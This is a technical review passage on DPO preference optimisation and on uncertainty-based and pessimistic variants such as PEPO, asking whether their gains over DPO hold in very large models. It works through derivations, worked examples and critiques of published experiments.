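# Do uncertainty-based and pessimistic preference-optimisation methods keep their gains in very large language models?

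## Background: learning from preferences, overoptimisation and pessimism

Offline preference optimisation is a stage of training in which a language model learns from a fixed set of comparisons between answers. Some variants estimate how uncertain each comparison is, or build caution into the training loss, and in published experiments they beat the standard method, direct preference optimisation (DPO). Researchers don't yet know whether these variants keep that advantage in very large models, because most tests have used models hundreds of times smaller than the largest ones.

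*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO with models of up to 6 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (Houliston, Pace and colleagues, 2024) tested its penalty on GPT-2 Medium, which has about 350 million. Later tests have used only somewhat larger models. *TUR-DPO* (Abas, Daneshfar and colleagues, 2026) weighted the DPO loss by uncertainty in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and *LatentCP-DPO* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested a new pessimistic variant in the same range. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) used models of up to 34 billion. K3, an open model released by Kimi (2026), has 2.8 trillion parameters, 350 times as many as an 8-billion-parameter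 model.

### From preference pairs to the DPO loss

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two answers, one of which an annotator (a person or another language model) preferred. The preferred answer is called "chosen" and the other "rejected". The model being trained is called the policy. For a prompt x, it gives every possible answer y a probability π(y|x), the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, which are the word fragments that the model produces one after another. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classes the usual offline form of preference optimisation as off-policy learning, in which the model learns from answers that it did not sample itself. This lets it learn from answers it would rarely produce, but nobody grades the answers it does produce as it changes.

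Learning from comparisons requires an assumption about where they come from. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for contests between two items. It supposes that every answer has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that the chance of an annotator preferring answer a to answer b depends only on the gap between their rewards:

P(a beats b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

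Equal rewards give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Adding the same amount to both rewards does not change these percentages, which makes DPO possible.

The older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fits a separate reward model to the comparisons and then trains the policy to maximise

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ is the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the policy from before preference training. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) over the policy's own answers, which measures how far the policy has moved from π₀. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty, so a smaller β lets the policy move further. Engineers include the penalty because a reward model is accurate only near the answers it learned from, and because without the penalty a policy may give one high-scoring answer over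 and over.

DPO reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. The derivation takes three steps.

1. Solve the objective. For any reward r, the best policy is π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x). It keeps the reference model's probabilities but multiplies up the answers with high reward, and Z(x) rescales the result so that the probabilities add to 1.
2. Rearrange the formula for the reward: r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x). Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, since it sums over every possible answer.
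3. Put this reward into the Bradley-Terry model. Only the gap between two rewards matters there, and the term with Z(x) is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels.

What remains is the probability of the observed preference, written in terms of the policy and the reference model alone. Training makes that probability as high as possible, or equivalently minimises

loss = −log σ( β log[π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)] )

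where y⁺ is the chosen answer and y⁻ the rejected one. The quantity β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] is the implicit reward of an answer. It is positive if the policy has made the answer more probable than it was under the reference model, and negative if less.

Suppose β = 0.1 and the reference model gives the chosen answer a natural log-probability of −40 and the rejected answer −38. Training starts with the policy equal to the reference model, so both implicit rewards are 0 and the loss is −log σ(0) = 0.693. Some steps later, the policy's log-probabilities are −42 for the chosen answer and −55 for the rejected one. The implicit rewards are now 0.1 × (−42 + 40) = −0.2 and 0.1 × (−55 + 38) = −1.7. The gap between them is 1.5, so the loss has dropped to −log σ(1.5) = −log 0.82 = 0.20.

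The loss has improved considerably even though the chosen answer has become about seven times less probable, because the rejected answer lost probability much faster. The probability that the two answers lost went to other answers, about which this pair contains no information. The numbers are made up, but the pattern is real. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, discuss the common observation that the implicit rewards of both answers fall during training. In their experiments, answers got better as these rewards fell, up to a certain point, and worse as they fell further.

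The loss is also sensitive to wrong labels, because its gradient weights each pair by σ(implicit reward of the rejected answer − implicit reward of the chosen answer). In the example, the weight starts at 0.5 and shrinks to 0.18 as the policy learns the right order. If the annotator had clicked on the wrong answer and the policy still ranked the two correctly with a gap of 1.5, the weight would be 0.82, four and a half times as large. A wrong label therefore has more influence when the policy ranks the pair correctly by a wider gap. Houliston and colleagues base their case for an uncertainty penalty on this property, and Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the same sensitivity to noisy labels.

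### Overoptimisation

Overoptimisation occurs when further training improves the training objective while the true quality of the answers falls. Barla and colleagues point out that quality can fall below that of the model before preference training. They add that the loss on held-out pairs is a poor way to detect this, because it is only a loose proxy for the quality of the model's answers. In DPO the effect grows with the KL budget, and Rafailov and colleagues often saw it before the first pass through the dataset was complete.

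In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) distinguish overoptimisation from ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does worse on fresh examples of the same kind. They argue that because a policy determines which answers come up, training can lead it to answers that no annotator ever compared, and whose quality cannot be judged from a fixed dataset. As evidence, they note that online methods, which keep collecting feedback on the policy's current answers, reduce the problem. Such feedback is expensive and often impractical.

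Huang and colleagues then ask whether the problem lies in the data or in the algorithm. A better loss can help only if the comparisons contain information that existing algorithms fail to use. Huang and colleagues think theory from offline reinforcement learning points to the algorithm, and all cautious DPO variants depend on this being at least partly right.

### Two kinds of uncertainty, and coverage

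Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty due to too little data, and more comparisons would remove it. It is high when only one annotator has compared a pair of answers, because a single label is weak evidence of what people in general prefer. If 1,000 annotators have compared a pair and split evenly, the true share who prefer each answer is within about three percentage points of one half. The next annotator's vote is still equally likely to go either way, but this reflects real ambiguity in the preferences, which more data can't remove.

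Papers on preference optimisation use the word "uncertainty" for both epistemic uncertainty and ambiguity in the preferences themselves. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), for example, deals with preferences that are less certain for some prompts than others, sometimes because the prompt leaves the task unclear. Houliston and colleagues want to reduce the influence of mislabelled and ambiguous pairs, but they estimate uncertainty with an ensemble, which is a tool for measuring epistemic uncertainty. The difference is important for the question of scale because a larger dataset reduces epistemic uncertainty but not ambiguity.

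An ensemble is a group of models trained separately on the same task. Their rewards agree where data are plentiful and differ where data are sparse, because each model extrapolates differently, so the spread of the rewards serves as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Training several full copies of a large language model takes a lot of compute and memory, so most ensembles in this field use LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA keeps the original weights fixed and, for each large weight matrix, trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has 16.8 million weights, two thin matrices of width 16 have about 131,000 weights in total, less than 1% as many. The ensemble can then share one copy of the large model and store only the thin matrices for each member.

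Coverage describes how well the answers in the dataset represent those that a good policy would give. A dataset of comparisons between long essays has poor coverage if the best answer to most prompts is two sentences long. The model's developers often do not control coverage. In UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, the answers come from a pool of models that includes GPT-4, and as Barla and colleagues note, someone training a small model on it has no access to the probabilities those models assigned to their answers. Steier (2026) notes in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* that an offline learner cannot improve the coverage of the dataset it is given, so it has to protect itself against the gaps. Theorists measure those gaps with a coverage coefficient.

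### Pessimism

The protection Steier has in mind is pessimism, which means acting on a deliberately low estimate of reward where the data provide little information. It comes from offline reinforcement learning, the study of how to choose actions using a fixed record of past ones. In *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) explain why pessimism is needed with the example of a learner that picks the action with the highest average reward in the record.

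Suppose ten answers all have a true reward of 0, and each trial returns that reward plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The data contain 100 trials of each of nine answers and one trial of the tenth. The nine averages mostly land within 0.1 or 0.2 of zero, while the estimate for the tenth can easily be 1 or −1. A learner that picks the highest average will pick the tenth about 44% of the time, and when it does, the estimate is too high by roughly 0.9 on average. Jin and colleagues call this a spurious correlation. Each estimate is unbiased on its own, but the highest one tends to belong to an answer with little data whose noise happened to be positive.

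Pessimism subtracts a multiple of the uncertainty from the estimated reward:

cautious reward = estimated reward − λ · uncertainty

*On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) uses the usual name for this quantity, the lower confidence bound, with λ as the level of pessimism. Agents that can still explore often add a bonus for uncertainty instead, to encourage them to try unfamiliar actions. Jin and colleagues get their offline method by flipping the sign of that bonus.

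Barla and colleagues illustrate the effect on DPO with two answers, one of which has a slightly higher estimate and a much greater uncertainty. With numbers, and λ = 1:

| | Estimated reward | Uncertainty | Cautious reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 1.05 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Answer B | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

A scores 0.05 higher than B without the penalty and 0.45 lower with it. Any λ above 0.1 is enough to reverse the ranking. If the reference model gives the two answers equal probability and β is 0.1, the policy from step 1 of the derivation gives A 62% of their combined probability without the penalty and about 1% with it.

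For two answers picked at random, A is the better bet if its estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. The case for B is that a language model chooses from a huge number of possible answers, and those with the highest estimates are disproportionately there by luck, like the tenth answer above.

There is also a guarantee, and for a single choice its proof fits in one line. Assume that λ = 1 and that the uncertainty u really does bound the error of every estimate. Let p be the answer with the highest cautious reward and b the answer that is truly best. Then

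true reward of p ≥ cautious reward of p ≥ cautious reward of b ≥ true reward of b − 2u(b)

The learner loses at most twice its uncertainty about the best answer. Its uncertainty about bad answers doesn't affect this bound, so the dataset needs to cover only good answers. Jin and colleagues prove a version of this result for sequences of decisions. However, if the uncertainty estimate misses large errors, the first inequality fails and the guarantee no longer holds. If the estimate is needlessly high for good answers, the learner rejects them. *On the Statistical Complexity* adds that pessimism does better when the dataset often includes good actions, and leaves open whether optimism might do better in other cases.

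Pessimism does not always need an explicit estimate of uncertainty. *Incorporating Explicit Uncertainty Estimates into Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) contrasts penalties like those above with methods that lower the value of unfamiliar actions through the training objective itself. DPO variants fall into the same two groups. The KL penalty resembles the second group, since it holds the policy near a model whose answers are familiar, but Huang and colleagues argue that it is too weak to prevent overoptimisation.

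### What "scale" can mean

Readers naturally take a claim that a gain does or does not scale to be about policy size, which is the number of parameters in the model that learns from the pairs. Three other quantities can also grow, and each could change the gain by itself.

The uncertainty estimator can differ in size from the policy. The uncertainty estimates for a 70-billion-parameter policy could come from an ensemble of 1-billion-parameter reward models or from LoRA adapters on the full model, and success with one arrangement would be weak evidence about the other. In plain DPO, the policy and the reward model are always the same size because the policy is also the implicit reward model.

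The penalty has less effect as preference data grows, because statistical uncertainty typically shrinks with the square root of the number of observations. With a hundred times as many comparisons, the uncertainties in the table would fall to 0.06 and 0.01, and if the estimates did not change, the two cautious rewards would tie at 0.99. With still more data, the penalty would no longer change the choice. A gain could therefore disappear without any change in the model.

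Finally, the amount of training covers both the number of passes over the data and the policy's KL divergence from its reference model. It is hard to hold fixed while model size varies. When Rafailov and colleagues trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters with the same values of β, the smallest moved much further from its reference model than the others. An experiment that matches β or the number of steps may therefore compare an overoptimised policy with one that is not overoptimised, and the difference could be mistaken for an effect of size.

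A reasonable threshold for a very large model is 70 billion parameters. That is about nine times the size at which most of the evidence stops and twice the 34 billion that Barla and colleagues reached, but only a fortieth of the size of Kimi K3.

Parameter counts have become ambiguous because most of the biggest open models are mixtures of experts. In a dense model, every parameter is used to produce every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, layers contain many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small router selects a few of them for each token. The total parameter count includes all experts, while the active count includes only those used for a given token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses Mixtral 8x7B to show that computation per token depends on the active count, while memory use and the capacity to store knowledge depend on the total. The gap between the two counts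 is much larger in newer models, according to *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025), *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) and Kimi's model card for K3.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 47 billion | 13 billion | 28% |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 3.2% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1 trillion | 49 billion | 4.9% |
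| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% |

Kimi K2 has slightly fewer active parameters than the 34-billion-parameter model on which Barla and colleagues tested their method, but about thirty times as many total parameters. K3 is the only one of the four models with more than 70 billion parameters by both measures.

It is unclear whether the active or total parameter count matters for overoptimisation, but there is weak evidence that the active count alone is not enough. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) reports that mixture-of-experts models overfit more to repeated data. Its largest models have about 1 billion active parameters and either 1 billion or 8.5 billion in total. Preference training often makes several passes over a small dataset, so the same could happen there. If it does, a trillion-parameter mixture of experts might benefit more from pessimistic or uncertainty-based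 methods than a dense model that uses the same computation per token.

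## Methods that estimate uncertainty and penalise it

An uncertainty penalty changes what a policy learns only if it differs between answers to the same prompt. A penalty that lowers every answer's reward by the same amount cancels out, just as log Z(x) did in the DPO derivation. Several published penalties cancel wholly or nearly, and their gains are small. PEPO, the ensemble method that Barla and colleagues tested on models of up to 34 billion parameters, avoids this problem and has better results, but it needs several models to generate each answer.

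### A subtracted penalty becomes a margin

Houliston and colleagues start with a small ensemble of reward models. For each answer, the ensemble gives a mean reward r and an uncertainty u, the standard deviation of the members' rewards. They replace the reward in the RLHF objective with r − u, then follow the same three steps used to derive DPO.

1. The best policy becomes π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp((r(x, y) − u(x, y))/β) / Z(x), so an uncertain answer gets less probability than its reward alone would earn.
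2. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x) + u(x, y).
3. Annotators choose according to the reward itself, without the penalty, so this r goes into the Bradley-Terry model. The Z(x) terms cancel and the uncertainties remain.

The result is the DPO loss with a margin added:

loss = −log σ( implicit reward of chosen − implicit reward of rejected + u(chosen) − u(rejected) )

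In the earlier example, the pair's implicit rewards differ by 1.5 and its weight in the DPO gradient is 0.18. If the uncertainty is 0.6 for the chosen answer and 0.1 for the rejected one, the margin is 0.5 and the weight falls to σ(−2) = 0.12, so training favours the uncertain chosen answer less strongly. If the two uncertainties are swapped, the weight rises to σ(−1) = 0.27 and the uncertain rejected answer loses probability faster. Both effects are pessimistic. But if the uncertainty is 0.6 for both answers, the margin is 0 and the loss is plain DPO, even though the rewards are least reliable in this case.

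Houliston and colleagues warn that the uncertainties of the chosen and rejected answers may cancel, and judging by their own figures, they appear to have nearly always done so. The average uncertainty over the test set was 0.039126999 for both chosen and rejected answers. The two match because the researchers converted each pair's scores into probabilities that add to 1 before measuring the spread across reward models, so the two probabilities always vary by the same amount. If the training penalties came from these probabilities, they cancelled exactly for every pair and the subtractive method was identical to DPO. If the penalties came from the raw scores, they may still have nearly cancelled. In the one pair for which the appendix prints raw scores, the uncertainties are 0.249 and 0.246.

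### The energy factor

To prevent the cancellation, Houliston and colleagues multiply the reward by a factor that shrinks as uncertainty grows, which they call an energy factor:

cautious reward = r · e^(−u/τ)

The constant τ sets the strength. The same three steps now lead to

loss = −log σ( e^(u(chosen)/τ) · implicit reward of chosen − e^(u(rejected)/τ) · implicit reward of rejected )

Each uncertainty applies only to its own answer, and if the two uncertainties are equal, they multiply the whole gap instead of cancelling out. However, the Z(x) terms no longer cancel, because log Z(x) has a different multiplier for each answer. Houliston and colleagues drop these terms, arguing that Z(x) is usually close to 1.

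A more serious problem with the derivation is that multiplying a reward by a number between 0 and 1 moves it towards zero, which lowers positive rewards but raises negative ones. Answers A and B from the earlier table have estimated rewards of 1.05 and 1.00 and uncertainties of 0.60 and 0.10. With τ = 1, their cautious rewards are 0.58 and 0.90, so B wins, as it did under the subtractive penalty. Subtracting 2 from both estimates only moves the arbitrary zero point of the reward scale and changes no preference in the Bradley-Terry model. But the estimates become −0.95 and −1.00, the cautious rewards become −0.52 and −0.90, and A wins despite being the riskier answer.

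Dropping log Z(x) partly repairs this, because it fixes the zero point. If Z(x) is 1, a reward is positive when the best policy gives the answer more probability than the reference model does, and negative when it gives less. Moving the rewards of uncertain answers towards zero then keeps the policy closer to the reference model on those answers. This is a kind of caution, but it isn't a lower confidence bound, because an uncertain answer that looks bad keeps more probability than its estimated reward would justify.

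Negative rewards are common. On the 50 test prompts where the ensemble was most uncertain, the average reward was −0.350 for chosen answers and −0.424 for rejected ones. The factor therefore tends to raise rewards, on the ensemble's scale, where uncertainty is greatest.

The factor also changes the speed of learning, in a direction that Houliston and colleagues did not intend. They want smaller updates on uncertain pairs. But the factor multiplies the gradient as well as the gap inside σ, and at the start of training the first effect is the larger one. At their middle setting the factor is 1.3 for an answer of average uncertainty. When it is 1.3 for both answers, the weights are:

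| Implicit reward gap (chosen minus rejected) | Weight in DPO | Weight with the energy factor |
|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 0.82 | 1.14 |
| 0 (start of training) | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 1.5 | 0.18 | 0.16 |

The updates shrink only once the gap exceeds about 1.1. The first row shows the mislabelled pair from the previous section. The penalty was meant to reduce the influence of such pairs, but the energy factor increases it by 39%.

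### The GPT-2 experiment

Houliston and colleagues used Anthropic-HH, a dataset of about 160,000 human comparisons of an AI assistant's replies. They trained five reward models from GPT-2, each on a random 90% of the data. The ensemble picked the answer people preferred in 67% of test pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. They then fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium, which has 355 million parameters, on the preferred answers, and trained it with LoRA for one further pass through the data under each loss. For plain DPO they searched over β, learning rate, batch size and LoRA settings. The penalised versions reused the best DPO settings, with penalty strengths of 10%, 30% and 50%.

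The ensemble's mean rewards for answers to 500 test prompts, with standard errors of 0.011 to 0.013, were:

| Source of the answers | Mean reward |
|---|---|
| Chosen answers in the dataset | 0.306 |
| Fine-tuned model before preference training | −0.026 |
| DPO | −0.001 |
| Subtractive penalty (10%, 30%, 50%) | −0.005, 0.021, −0.015 |
| Energy factor (10%, 30%, 50%) | 0.056, 0.099, 0.097 |

The subtractive penalty made no clear difference, which is expected if the uncertainties cancel. The energy factor's best gain is 0.100, about six standard errors. It also did better than DPO on the 50 most uncertain prompts, scoring −0.083 at the 30% setting compared with −0.271 for DPO.

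However, the DPO baseline was weak. It improved on its starting model by only 0.025, less than two standard errors, despite the long search for good settings. Houliston and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 Medium may be too small to learn this dataset's preferences well. If DPO had barely begun to learn, a loss with larger early updates would beat it whether or not those updates depended on uncertainty. And if uncertainty varied little between pairs, the 30% setting was close to plain DPO with β raised from 0.6 to 0.78. The search covered β values of 0.6 and 1 but nothing in between. One run of DPO at 0.78 would show how much the uncertainty estimates contributed.

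The scoring is a further weakness, because the ensemble that supplied the penalties also scored the answers. Training with the penalties therefore gave those policies some information about the scoring that the DPO policy lacked, though this was limited because only the spread of the rewards entered training, not the rewards themselves. The overlap would matter less if the ensemble scored answers reliably, but it disagrees with the human annotator on a third of pairs, and in an example in the appendix it scores a bad answer far above a good one. The prompt asks which herbs can cure cancer. The dataset's chosen answer, which tells the user not to rely on herbs and explains why, scores 0.648. An answer from a policy with the subtractive penalty, a rambling list of remedies that includes fluoxetine (an antidepressant) and "Lampshade", scores 3.125. The energy-factor policy's answer at the 30%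 setting, general advice on diet and rest that names no herb, scores 2.516. The DPO policy's answer, two sentences that promise some suggestions and then stop, scores −0.270.

The ensemble's uncertainty was also only slightly higher for the answer with the lampshade (0.272) than for the sensible one (0.249), so a penalty based on it would have done little to discourage nonsense. The 0.100 gain was measured on a proxy that overoptimisation could itself raise, so it is very weak evidence about the quality of answers, even at 355 million parameters.

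### PEPO: the minimum over several policies

PEPO stands for pessimistic ensemble-based preference optimisation. Barla and colleagues dispense with separate reward models and train an ensemble of policies. They split the preference pairs into L equal parts with no overlap and train one LoRA adapter on each part, using the DPO loss with a small constant margin, 0.1, inside σ. The margin plays the same role as u(chosen) − u(rejected) in the loss above, but changing it made no substantial difference to their results. The pessimism comes from the way they combine the policies:

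probability of an answer ∝ the lowest probability that any member gives it

The member with the lowest probability for an answer also assigns it the lowest implicit reward, so taking the minimum amounts to trusting the least favourable of L reward estimates. The full formula also adjusts each member for each prompt, to put their implicit rewards on a common scale. With two members, three possible answers and no such adjustment, it works like this:

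| Answer | Member 1 | Member 2 | Minimum | PEPO | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

Neither member's favourite survives. B wins because both members find it fairly likely. The penalty differs from answer to answer, so it doesn't cancel.

A language model has far too many possible answers for anyone to compute the PEPO column directly. Barla and colleagues use rejection sampling, a standard way of drawing from a distribution known only up to a constant:

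1. Sample a complete answer from one member.
2. Divide the lowest probability that any member gives this answer by the probability from the member that produced it.
3. Accept the answer with that probability, and otherwise start again.

In the example, sampling from member 1 produces A 60% of the time, but only one in six of those A samples passes. The overall pass rate is 50%, which is the sum of the minimum column.

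The procedure is exact but slow for long answers, because small differences between members' token probabilities compound. If one member gives each of 300 tokens a log-probability 0.02 lower than the member that wrote them, the chance of acceptance is e^(−6), or about one in 400. Barla and colleagues found that acceptance fell towards zero as training went on. The sampler repeatedly reached its limit of about 16 attempts per answer, and generating and judging answers to 805 benchmark prompts took about 80 hours on one A100 GPU.

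They therefore use a token-level version for their main results. At each position in the answer, it takes each candidate token's lowest probability across the ensemble and rescales these minimums to add to 1, which is easy because a vocabulary is finite and fairly small. The same job then takes 1.25 hours. With the setting they report, the model always picks the token with the highest minimum.

Barla and colleagues also tried a relaxed form of rejection sampling that replaces the minimum with the members' average probability minus η times their standard deviation. For two members, η = 1 gives the minimum. They got better results with η = 0.1, and this version had the highest win rate in their comparison on Llama, above token-level PEPO and DPO. In the three-answer example, η = 0.1 gives rounded probabilities of 0.34, 0.36 and 0.29, almost the same as the plain average. Averaging several models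 often improves predictions without any pessimism, so part of PEPO's gain may come from using an ensemble. A run with the plain average of the same adapters would separate the effect of averaging from that of pessimism.

### PEPO's results at 7 to 8 billion parameters

Barla and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback and tested on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 varied prompts. For each prompt, a judge model (Llama-3-70B-Instruct) compared the trained model's answer with one from the same model before preference training. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge chose the trained model's answer. The researchers evaluated every method after each epoch (one pass through its training data).

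On every starting model tested, DPO's win rate rose for the first few epochs and then fell sharply. PEPO's rose and levelled off if the ensemble was large enough, which meant three members for Llama and two for the 7-billion-parameter models, Zephyr and Mistral. Adding more members made Zephyr and Mistral perform worse because each adapter had less data to learn from.

At each method's best epoch, the win rates in percent, with standard errors, were:

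| Starting model | PEPO (token-level) | χ²PO | DPO+SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion | 76.1 ± 1.5 | 70.7 ± 1.6 | 69.7 ± 1.6 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 87.2 ± 1.2 | 82.8 ± 1.3 | 72.4 ± 1.6 |

χ²PO and DPO+SFT are rival methods that build caution into the loss. PEPO's lead over χ²PO is 5.4 points on Llama and 4.4 on Mistral, in both cases about two and a half standard errors if one treats the results as independent. This is much better evidence than the GPT-2 experiment provides. The models are capable, the judge had no part in training, and the rivals are designed for the same problem.

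The comparison with DPO itself is harder to interpret. The table of best epochs leaves DPO out, and the curves show the largest difference late in training, when DPO has already overoptimised. Anyone who stopped DPO at its peak would see a smaller gain. Barla and colleagues argue that developers can't find the peak, because the loss on held-out pairs is a poor guide and nobody can monitor win rates during training. But they measured win rates after every epoch themselves. For the 8-billion-parameter model, this took about 30 minutes on a single GPU, against 3.6 hours to train DPO for an epoch. Developers of very large models have enough compute to do the same with a separate set of prompts.

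The DPO and PEPO curves also reflect unequal amounts of training. In one epoch, each of PEPO's L adapters sees 1/L of the data and takes 1/L as many steps as the DPO model, so with three adapters, each needs three epochs to take as many steps as DPO takes in one. Some of PEPO's stability could come from this lighter training. Training a single adapter on a third of the data and using it alone would show how much of the stability comes from training less.

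### PEPO at 34 billion parameters

The Yi-34B run uses the largest model of any test in this section, and it supports the claim that PEPO's advantage over DPO does not disappear between 8 and 34 billion parameters. Barla and colleagues write that PEPO "still performs convincingly" at this size, and they list Yi-34B among the models on which DPO's win rate rises and then drops.

The result for PEPO at 34 billion parameters appears only as curves of win rate by epoch, with no numerical win rates in the text or a table. This makes it hard to tell whether the gain is larger or smaller than at 8 billion, and a forecast for still larger models would need that comparison. The 34-billion test also compares PEPO only with DPO. The win rates for χ²PO and DPO+SFT cover Llama and Mistral, so it is unknown whether PEPO keeps its lead over them at 34 billion.

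The starting model is also unclear. The main text links to Yi-34B, a base model without instruction training, while the appendix names Yi-34B-Chat. All win rates are against the starting model, and a base model would be much easier to beat than a chat model.

Several limits apply to PEPO's results at every size:

- All runs used one random seed. The standard errors reflect variation between prompts and not between training runs, which might move a win rate by a few points.
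- All training used LoRA with matrices of width 16. Full fine-tuning can move a policy further, and might change both how fast DPO overoptimises and how much the members disagree.
- There was one benchmark and one judge. AlpacaEval 2 says little about mathematics, code or factual accuracy, where a loss of quality might look quite different.
- The tuning was uneven. Barla and colleagues tried ensembles of two, three and four members, but report a single setting each for DPO, χ²PO and DPO+SFT.

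The computation needed to generate answers is a separate obstacle in very large models. Each token requires a pass through the model for every ensemble member, so an ensemble of three needs roughly three times the computation of a single model. This extra computation recurs with every user request, whereas training happens once. Memory is a smaller problem, because each adapter adds only about 0.5% to 1.5% to the parameter count. PEPO also doesn't produce a single set of weights that later training could start from, so Barla and colleagues recommend it only as the last training step. Someone could train a single model to imitate the ensemble, but they would then have to show that it keeps the gain.

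### Distilling a family of reward models

Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, keep a single policy and build the uncertainty into its training target. They start from a defect in DPO. Most pairs have a single label, and the loss on such a pair keeps falling however large the implicit reward gap grows. They prove that if no answer appears in more than one pair and the policy can set each answer's probability freely, DPO drives every gap towards infinity whatever the value of β, and a larger β only slows this down. The loss can then be at its lowest even when the policy gives the chosen answers almost no probability. They argue that these assumptions are more realistic than they look, because policies have billions of parameters and far fewer pairs to fit.

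Their remedy is to fit a reward model first and then train the policy to reproduce its reward gaps:

loss = ( reward gap from the reward model − implicit reward gap of the policy )²

If the reward model's scores for two responses differ by 1.5, the policy's implicit rewards should differ by the same amount, and a larger gap raises the loss. Developers can compute all the reward model's scores once, before training the policy. Unlike DPO's implicit reward model, this one can be any size, so a large policy could learn from small reward models, or a small policy from large ones.

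One reward model may be wrong, so Fisch and colleagues extend the method to a family of them. In their 2024 preprint, the policy should improve on the reference model as much as possible according to whichever reward model in the family is least favourable to it. The practical loss combines the distillation loss for the reward model that the policy currently matches best with a penalty on KL(π₀ ‖ π), the divergence from the reference model to the policy. This divergence is large when the policy gives very low probability to answers that are likely under the reference model.

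Their theorem links the two by stating that the worst-case aim selects, from the policies that are each optimal for one reward model, the policy closest to the reference model. This requires the family of reward models to contain mixtures of its members. Suppose there are two answers, equally likely under the reference model, and two reward models. One scores the answers 1 and 0, and the other scores them 0 and 1. Any move away from the reference model lowers the expected reward under one of the two, so the best worst case is not to move. The theorem's rule would instead select a policy that is optimal for one of the two reward models. In practice, then, most of the caution has to come from the KL penalty.

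The family of reward models can also be too small to contain a good one, or so varied that every change to the policy scores worse under at least one member, which keeps the policy where it started.

Fisch and colleagues found that distillation did about as well as earlier direct methods when the preference data were unbiased, and significantly better than DPO when the data were biased. This suggests that the gain depends on flaws in the data. If so, a very large model could still benefit from distillation if its training data were flawed, while a small one might not if its data were clean.

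### A learned anchor and a penalty from counts

Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Preference Optimization with Uncertainty-aware Utility Anchor*, introduce a method called UAPO. It learns a threshold for each prompt, the anchor, and trains the policy to put the chosen answer's implicit reward above it and the rejected answer's below it:

loss = −log σ( implicit reward of chosen − anchor ) − log σ( anchor − implicit reward of rejected )

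The two terms are separate, so the method can learn from unpaired good or bad answers. Wang and colleagues interpret the anchor as an uncertainty penalty and derive a policy proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp((r(x, y) − anchor(x))/β). But the anchor depends only on the prompt, so it lowers the reward of every answer to that prompt equally and cancels out when the probabilities are rescaled to add to 1. UAPO may still help by changing the course of training, but it does not make the policy favour well-supported answers over uncertain ones.

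The results are mixed compared with DPO. Scores are in percent, the AlpacaEval 2 scores include a correction for answer length, and Arena-Hard is a benchmark of 500 technical problems.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2: DPO | AlpacaEval 2: UAPO | Arena-Hard: DPO | Arena-Hard: UAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 20.5 | 23.1 | 13.4 | 11.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.2 | 41.2 | 33.9 | 32.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 68.8 | 70.2 | 58.4 | 58.8 |

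Wang and colleagues also list the AlpacaEval 2 scores that other researchers had published for DPO on the same models. These scores, 26.8 for Mistral and 48.2 for Llama, are both higher than UAPO's. They attribute the difference to the version of GPT used as judge. Two measurements of the same baseline differ by more than UAPO's largest gain.

Such a method should help more when labels are noisy. Wang and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected answers in 40% of pairs and tested the anchor with SimPO, a DPO variant that needs no reference model. The anchor raised the length-corrected score by 1.6 points on Mistral and 1.8 on Llama, but lowered the uncorrected win rate on Llama by 2.1 points.

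Ahmed, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning*, estimate uncertainty by counting comparisons. They treat the answers to a prompt as points in a network, joined by a link whenever annotators have compared them, with more comparisons making a stronger link. An answer with few or weak links gets a large error bound κ. The cautious policy assumes that each reward is as low as its bound allows, which has a convenient consequence:

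cautious policy ∝ DPO policy · exp(−κ/β)

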